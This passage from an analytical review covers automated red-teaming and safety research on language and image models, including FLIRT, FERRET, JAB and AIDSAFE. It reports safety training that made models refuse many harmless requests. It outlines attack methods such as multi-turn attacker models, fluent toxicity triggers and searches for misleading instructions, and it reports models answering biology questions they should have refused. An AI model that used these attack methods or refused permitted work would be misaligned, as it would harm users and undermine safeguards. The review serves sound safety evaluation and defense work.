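Mehrabi and her colleagues tested the effect of classifier error by randomly flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels. Scoring still did best, with 77.6% at 20% noise compared with 40.5% for the baseline. But random errors have no pattern an attacker could learn to exploit, so this test doesn't rule out the raw-meat problem. Human graders would help, and FLIRT allows for them, but the researchers preferred classifiers partly to spare people from seeing disturbing images.

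### FERRET and conversations

Each FLIRT attack is a single prompt, but real users can keep talking to a chatbot. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta system that holds whole conversations. Its attacker model reads each reply and chooses among seven known strategies for the next message, but someone has to give GOAT a goal for each conversation.

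In FERRET, Mehrabi and colleagues combined the two approaches. Her three co-authors had all worked on GOAT. FERRET has three parts, which the paper calls expansions:

- Horizontal expansion finds conversation openers. The attacker receives a description of a type of forbidden content, a strategy and a few examples, along with a sample of its own earlier openers labeled as successes or failures.
- Vertical expansion extends each opener into a conversation. At every turn the attacker reads the target's replies, chooses a strategy and writes the next message, which can combine text and images.
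- Meta expansion lets the attacker invent strategies that aren't on the list it received.

The researchers adapted FLIRT and GOAT to use images and compared them with FERRET. Each method produced 3,900 attacks on each target. FERRET and GOAT had three turns and FLIRT had one. The judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta.

| Target model | FLIRT | GOAT | FERRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Maverick | 12.8% | 18.1% | 21.7% |
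| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

FERRET did best on all three, although chance could explain its 1.5-point lead over GOAT on Claude Haiku. GOAT was also at a disadvantage because it works from specific goals and the researchers gave it only broad policies. The experiments don't test meta expansion separately, so they can't show whether the invented strategies helped.

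Most of FERRET's lead over FLIRT came from the extra turns. When the researchers limited FERRET to one turn against Llama Maverick, its success rate was 13.7%, barely above FLIRT's 12.8%. FERRET's success rate also depended on which earlier openers the attacker saw. It was 33.0% with only past successes, 21.7% with a random mix and 16.2% with only failures. But the paper doesn't report how varied the attacks were in the 33.0% version, and FLIRT's results suggest that an attacker shown only successes may repeat itself.

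Trained human raters then labeled some of the attacks on Llama Maverick. They found violations in 27.4% of 1,000 three-turn FERRET conversations. For single-turn attacks, they found violations in 6% of 250 FERRET attacks and 4.8% of 250 FLIRT attacks. This difference, about 15 violations against 12, is too small to show that either method is better.

The human ratings support using several turns. Three separate prompts that each succeed 6% of the time would produce at least one violation in at most 18% of attempts, well below 27.4%, so the later turns seem to do more than add extra chances of a violation.

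The human raters found fewer than half as many violations as Llama Guard in single-turn attacks and more than Llama Guard in conversations, although Mehrabi and her colleagues say the human and automatic results align. One possibility could explain all these figures: Llama Guard caught about half of the real violations and wrongly flagged about 11% of harmless exchanges. If so, most of the single-turn attacks it counted as successful had failed. This estimate assumes that the raters were right, but only one person labeled each conversation.

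### Comparing success rates

FLIRT's success rate was 85.2% against Stable Diffusion in 2023 and 12.8% against Llama Maverick in 2026. The two tests used different attackers, judges and definitions of harm, and the first target produced images while the second produced text. The drop therefore doesn't show that models became several times safer or that FLIRT stopped working. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates are comparable if they estimate the same sort of quantity and both measure it accurately.

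Even with everything else equal, a judge's errors can distort the comparison. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR and FPR are the judge's true and false positive rates. If attacks never work on a model, α is zero, but with a judge that wrongly flags 11% of harmless outputs, the measured success rate would still be 11%.

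Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. Pavlova and colleagues reported that GOAT succeeded 97% of the time against Llama 3.1, compared with 18.1% in the FERRET paper, but they counted a goal as met if any of ten attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 18.1% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed with probability 1 − 0.819<sup>10</sup>, or about 86%. The counting method could therefore explain much of the gap, although the models and test questions also differed.

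### Agents and frontier risks

Mehrabi's later work at Amazon extended red teaming to AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) simulates a society of 100 agents with specialties such as finance, food and science. An attacker model called the kaleidoscope writes a scenario for one or more of them. Another model selects which agent acts next and sets each agent's beliefs or emotions. Judges then score every agent from −2 (catastrophic harm) to 2 (very helpful), and the kaleidoscope uses the results to write harder scenarios.

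Scenarios with several agents were always more likely to expose unsafe behavior than those with one. The paper suggests that agents may behave less safely when they interact, but a scenario counts as unsafe if even one agent misbehaves. If each agent had an independent 20% chance of misbehaving, a scenario would be unsafe 20% of the time with one agent and 49% of the time with three, even though interaction had no effect. Comparing the rate of unsafe behavior per agent would be a better test of whether interaction matters.

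The paper also says that the safety ranking of the four target models stayed the same when the researchers changed the kaleidoscope, but its own results contradict this, because whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Nova Pro looked safer depended on the attacker. When Amazon's Nova Lite wrote the scenarios, Claude behaved unsafely in 70% to 82% of them and Nova Pro in 24% to 33%. When DeepSeek R1 wrote them, the figures were 27% to 66% for Claude and 50% to 70% for Nova Pro.

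In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) used a similar simulation to help decide whether to release the model. Amazon's safety framework sets thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of dangerous AI research. The simulation flagged Nova Premier in 56% of scenarios, compared with 33% for the older Nova Pro, but Amazon's review found that none of the behavior crossed a threshold. Krishna and colleagues concluded that Nova Premier was safe to release.

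Nemesys Insights, an outside reviewer, tested the model on 120 questions about biology. The model directly answered 78, including 44 that experts had said it definitely should not answer. Nemesys concluded that the model showed a capability necessary but not sufficient to cross the threshold for biological threats. "Safe to release" therefore meant that the model fell short of the threshold, even though it often answered questions it should have refused.

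METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, agreed that Nova Premier had not crossed the threshold for automated research. But safety filters were running during some of the tests, and METR advised repeating those tests without filters in case the filters had hidden what the model could do. METR reached the same conclusion about a later model in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), relying mainly on results that Amazon had supplied.

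### Publishing attacks and the limits of red teaming

A method that helps developers find unsafe outputs can also help other people produce them. Mehrabi and colleagues acknowledged this in the FLIRT paper but judged that the benefits outweighed the harm, and they released their code. The FERRET paper similarly argues that developers need to find weaknesses before the public does, and says its method is meant for controlled settings. *Kaleidoscopic Teaming* recommends using its framework only to make agents safer.

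None of these papers measures either side of the trade-off. The benefit also depends on developers fixing what they find. Neither the FLIRT nor the FERRET paper repairs a target model and retests it, although Mehrabi's JAB method, covered in the next section, combines attack with defense.

Critics doubt that outsiders can tell whether such repairs happen. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red teaming exercises, mostly by companies, and 104 research papers, including FLIRT. All six exercises found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model, and the public reports often made it hard to judge whether developers had dealt with the risks. Feffer and colleagues wrote that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They didn't dismiss red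 teaming, because each exercise revealed harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed.

This criticism is mostly about how companies use and report red teaming, and publishing a method in full partly addresses it. The complaint about vague goals applies more directly to FLIRT, because its definition of an unsafe image includes anything that might be offensive or cause anxiety, and people will disagree about what that covers. FERRET is more precise because it tests against Llama Guard's written policies.

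But *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that borrowed policies have problems too, based on interviews with 22 people who create or use red teaming datasets. Those who reused a dataset or classifier often adopted its definition of harm and rarely questioned it. They seldom asked who might be harmed, and none had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming. Some also found automatic judges inconsistent. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and only three came from industry, so the interviews may not reflect practice at companies like Amazon and Meta.

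Nineteen of the 22 tested only single prompts, a gap that FERRET helps to fill. But FERRET still relies on borrowed definitions, because Llama Guard supplies both the list of harms and the verdict on each attack. If the list omits a harm, FERRET doesn't target it and can't count it.

The wording of the attacker's instructions can also change the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the attacker and search method the same and varied only the instructions, across about 20,800 usable attacks. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. The instructions came from only five templates, so other differences between the templates may explain part of these gaps. FLIRT and FERRET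 both depend on examples that people chose, and different examples could change their success rates even if the target model stayed the same.

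## Preventing harmful outputs

Three of Mehrabi's methods for preventing harmful outputs change the model's input without changing the model itself. They do this by hiding a word, adding an instruction or asking the user a question. A fourth method changes the model's training data.

### Hiding the words that trigger toxic replies

Some automatic attacks on language models use nonsense strings, which a filter can easily spot. *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers* (Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack that uses fluent remarks suited to the conversation. A program collects single words that tend to provoke toxic text, uses them to prompt a chatbot for ten possible remarks, and picks one by its toxicity score.

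The researchers tested this attack in 100 conversations between two copies of DialoGPT, a small chatbot model. Human raters judged that about 20% of the attacks drew a toxic reply. The attacking remarks were fluent but often harmful. The strongest version chose the most toxic of the ten remarks, and its choices averaged 0.61 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. A version that chose the least toxic remark averaged 0.10 and was the least effective, although it still drew at least one toxic reply.

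The defense has four steps:

1. A classifier checks the chatbot's draft reply. If the draft isn't toxic, the chatbot sends it.
2. If the draft is toxic, an explanation tool finds the word in it that contributed most to the classifier's verdict.
3. A second tool finds the word in the other speaker's remark that did most to produce that toxic word.
4. The program masks the word in the remark and the chatbot writes a new reply. If the new reply is also toxic, the program masks more words and tries again.

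Mehrabi's work on unfair classifiers used a similar idea, tracing a bad result to an input and then reducing that input's influence.

Mehrabi and colleagues compared the defense with two simpler ones. The first changes the subject whenever a draft is toxic, choosing from 1,087 safe topics. The second masks the word that the attacker planted, though a real defender wouldn't know which word that was. Mehrabi's defense and changing the subject both removed every toxic reply, according to the classifier Toxic-bert. Masking the planted word removed 75% of toxic replies for the strongest attack and none for the attack whose remarks were least toxic, because other words in a remark can matter more than the planted one.

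People then rated 27 conversations for each defense. Mehrabi's defense scored highest for fluency and relevance, while the defense of changing the subject scored poorly on relevance.

The toxicity score is perfect because the program keeps masking words until Toxic-bert rates the reply as non-toxic, so other classifiers give a better test. The researchers applied one round of masking to GPT-2, an early language model, on about 100,000 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts collection. Toxic outputs fell by 81% according to Toxic-bert, but by only 31% according to Perspective API and 23% according to a third classifier. The researchers found that Perspective API matched human judgments best, so 31% is probably the most realistic figure.

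The defense shouldn't affect ordinary conversation much, since it acts only when the classifier flags a draft reply. When it acts, it may hide a word that the user's meaning depended on. The researchers acknowledge that it can fail when no single word makes a reply toxic. It also needs a model that explanation tools can analyze. For other models, a defender would have to analyze a substitute model, which may work less well.

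### Searching for better instructions

*JAB* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) avoids that last problem because it needs only the target model's outputs. It starts every prompt with a short instruction, called a belief, such as "Avoid hateful comments." An attacker model searches for prompts that draw toxic text while a belief generator searches for beliefs that prevent it. Both searches are based on FLIRT's feedback loop.

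Let G be the target model's reply to an input and F the toxicity of that reply, from 0 to 1. In each round, the attacker writes a prompt a, which receives the score:

Score(a) = F(G(b* + a)) + λF(G(a))

Here b* is the best belief found so far, b* + a means the belief followed by the prompt, and λ is a weight that the researchers set to 1. Suppose one prompt draws a reply with a toxicity of 0.9 on its own and 0.2 with the best belief, for a score of 1.1. Another draws 0.7 on its own and 0.6 with the belief, for a score of 1.3. The second prompt ranks higher because the belief only slightly reduces the toxicity of the reply, and the attacker learns to write more prompts like it.

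The belief generator also writes a new belief b in each round. Its score is the average safety of the target's replies to a set of attack prompts, A:

Score(b) = average over all a in A of [1 − F(G(b + a))]

In the full version of JAB, A contains four seed prompts and every prompt the attacker has written so far. The program rescores older beliefs every round, so a belief that stopped early attacks can lose its place when stronger attacks appear. A version that needs less computation uses only the seeds and the newest prompt. After 100 rounds, the researchers kept the best belief and added it to every test input.

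In one test, a new attacker with different seeds wrote 1,000 prompts and adapted to the target's replies. The other test used the fixed prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows how often each model's output was toxic. BELIEVE is an earlier method that scores beliefs against a fixed set of prompts.

| Belief added | GPT-Neo, changing prompts | Falcon, changing prompts | GPT-Neo, fixed prompts | Falcon, fixed prompts |
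|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 15.1% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| From BELIEVE | 1.5% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| From JAB, cheaper version | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| From JAB, full version | 0.1% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

JAB did best in every column, but most of the improvement on changing prompts came from having a belief at all. For GPT-Neo, BELIEVE had already reduced toxic outputs from 46.2% to 1.5%. The test with changing prompts may also exaggerate the effect of beliefs, because the attacker learns from its successes and has few left to learn from once a belief blocks most of them. On fixed prompts the gains were much smaller, and the belief from BELIEVE made GPT-Neo slightly worse.

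The paper doesn't test the simple beliefs that people wrote as seeds, so we can't tell how much the search improved on an instruction like "Avoid hateful comments."

It also doesn't measure how much the belief reduces ordinary usefulness. A belief that made the target evade every question would score excellently, since the score is based only on low toxicity. Because the same belief precedes every input, any loss of usefulness would affect harmless requests too. Mehrabi and colleagues suggest choosing a different belief for each input in future work.

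### Asking what a prompt means

An image generator may produce the wrong picture when a prompt has more than one meaning. In *Resolving Ambiguities in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) present TIED, a system that puts a language model between the user and the image generator to find out which meaning the user wants.

In the prompt "The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is green," "it" could refer to the bird or the butterfly. In one version of TIED, the language model asks "Is the bird green?" and a user who wants a green bird says yes. In the other, the model offers two readings, one with a green bird and one with a green butterfly, and the user picks the first. In both versions, the program adds "The bird is green" to the prompt and sends it to the image generator. The language model learns the task in context from six examples.

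According to *CCG Diffusion* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, most research on ambiguous sentences has used existing pictures to work out their meaning. TIED has no picture to work from, so it relies on the user to clarify the meaning.

The researchers also built a benchmark, TAB, with 1,200 ambiguous prompts and 4,690 possible readings. In 510 of the prompts, the ambiguity comes from grammar or from a word like "it". Another 355 describe a person without giving traits such as gender. The rest are more complex, combined or miscellaneous cases.

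In the 2022 preprint *Is the Elephant Flying?*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues first tested whether language models could generate useful questions. The best of three small models, GPT-Neo, scored 0.60 out of 1 on ROUGE, a measure of how many words its questions shared with the expected ones. A person also tried the system and left useless questions unanswered. Some questions were odd, such as "is the animal a mammal?" for "An image of a biologist".

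The second test was whether clarification led to the right picture. OpenAI's DALL-E and another generator, DALL-E Mega, made four images for each prompt with and without the added sentence. A model then answered a question about each image, such as "Is the bird green?" If the answer was yes, the image counted as matching the user's intention. Three people also judged each image in a sample of 400. Across types of ambiguity, their results correlated with the automatic ones at 0.83 for DALL-E Mega and 0.75 for OpenAI's DALL-E.

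Across more than 15,000 images, clarification improved the match with the user's intention by over 11% on average. That figure covers only cases in which a person had found the language model's question or suggestions useful. Typical users would also get useless questions, so they would benefit less on average. The automatic check is also lenient, since it would pass a picture in which both animals are green.

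Clarification made the results worse for some prompts with prepositional phrases, such as "The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate." The researchers attribute this to image generators' trouble with prepositions. They also left detecting ambiguous prompts to later work, and without that step the system might question people whose prompts are already clear.

The same method also applies to fairness. The prompt "An image of a doctor" doesn't specify gender, age or skin color, so the image generator fills them in. If it almost always draws a man, it reinforces a stereotype, even though no single picture is wrong. TIED can generate a question about whether the doctor is a woman and let the user decide.

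The paper illustrates this with florists and diplomats, whose pictures become more varied when the prompt specifies a trait. But it doesn't measure whether real users would ask for more varied people. Someone who ignores the question still gets the generator's default image of a doctor, and someone who expects doctors to be men can ask for a man. TIED therefore gives users more control without making the generator's defaults any fairer. The benchmark also covers only three traits with two values each: male or female, dark or light skin, and young or old.

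### Training models to reason about policies

Developers can also train a model to consider safety rules before it answers. This requires examples of good reasoning, which are expensive to have people write. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) had language models write them instead, using a method called AIDSAFE. An earlier, related method, *Data Advisor* (Wang, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024), used a language model to summarize the safety examples written so far, identify a missing topic such as cyberbullying, and guide the next examples toward it.

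AIDSAFE produces each example in four steps:

1. A language model lists the good and malicious intentions that could lie behind a request.
2. An agent reads five safety policies, then writes its reasoning and a draft response.
3. Two agents take turns correcting the reasoning and the response. They stop when one agrees with the other or after three rounds.
4. A refiner removes repetitive or deceptive reasoning and writes the final response.

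In one example, a user asks how to make poison for garden pests. The finished reasoning is that homemade poison could hurt people or other animals, so the response should suggest safer alternatives.

The researchers produced reasoning and responses for 5,000 harmful prompts and 5,000 ordinary ones. They used most of these to train two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, of which only Qwen already had safety training. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the datasets' original responses, which contained no reasoning.

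| Test | Mistral: untrained / responses only / AIDSAFE | Qwen: untrained / responses only / AIDSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, BeaverTails | 76.0 / 79.6 / 96.0% | 94.1 / 88.0 / 97.0% |
| Safe replies, WildChat | 31.0 / 33.5 / 86.0% | 95.5 / 59.4 / 96.5% |
| Safe replies to jailbreaks | 51.1 / 67.0 / 94.0% | 72.8 / 59.5 / 95.4% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 98.8 / 87.6 / 91.8% | 99.2 / 98.0 / 93.6% |
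| Correct answers, MMLU | 35.4 / 31.4 / 34.5% | 75.8 / 55.7 / 60.5% |

"Untrained" here means without the additional training. The harmful training prompts came from BeaverTails, and the researchers kept some for the test. WildChat contains real requests from users, and MMLU is a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The harmless requests include alarming words, such as "kill" in "How to kill a Python program?"

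AIDSAFE made Mistral much safer, even on WildChat prompts unlike those in its training. Qwen was already safe on ordinary harmful prompts, so its main gain was against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. But Qwen's MMLU score fell by 15 points, which is a large loss, although the paper describes "minimal regression" in usefulness. Training on responses without the reasoning reduced the score even more, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

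Amazon Science's *Multiagent AI for generating chain-of-thought training data* reports an average improvement of 29% across benchmarks, which matches the average of the ten percentage changes between the untrained and AIDSAFE models in the table. More than half of that average comes from Mistral's result on WildChat, which nearly tripled. The other nine changes average about 12%.

The jailbreak test combined 313 harmful prompts with 12 fixed techniques. Kumarage and colleagues left out techniques that need another language model to write the attack. The high scores therefore don't show how well the models would resist an attacker that learns from their replies, as FLIRT's does.

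The researchers also trained models on reasoning that a single language model wrote without any deliberation. These models were about as safe as those trained on deliberated reasoning but refused many more harmless requests. Deliberation seems to have helped mainly by reducing needless refusals.

A further stage of training brought many of those refusals back. It used pairs of good and bad reasoning to teach the model to prefer the good. Because the newly trained Mistral rarely reasoned badly, the researchers reversed JAB and searched for harmful beliefs that would mislead it. Training on the resulting pairs raised Mistral's safety on WildChat from 86.0% to 94.2%, but the share of harmless requests it didn't refuse fell from 91.8% to 80.7%. With pairs made by a standard method, safety reached 100% and that share fell to 51.8%.

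The policies may have contributed to the refusals. One of the five is titled "Helpfulness and Respectfulness", but its text in the paper's appendix repeats the policy on hate and harassment word for word. This could be a copying error in the paper, but if the agents received the same text, none of their five policies required them to be helpful.
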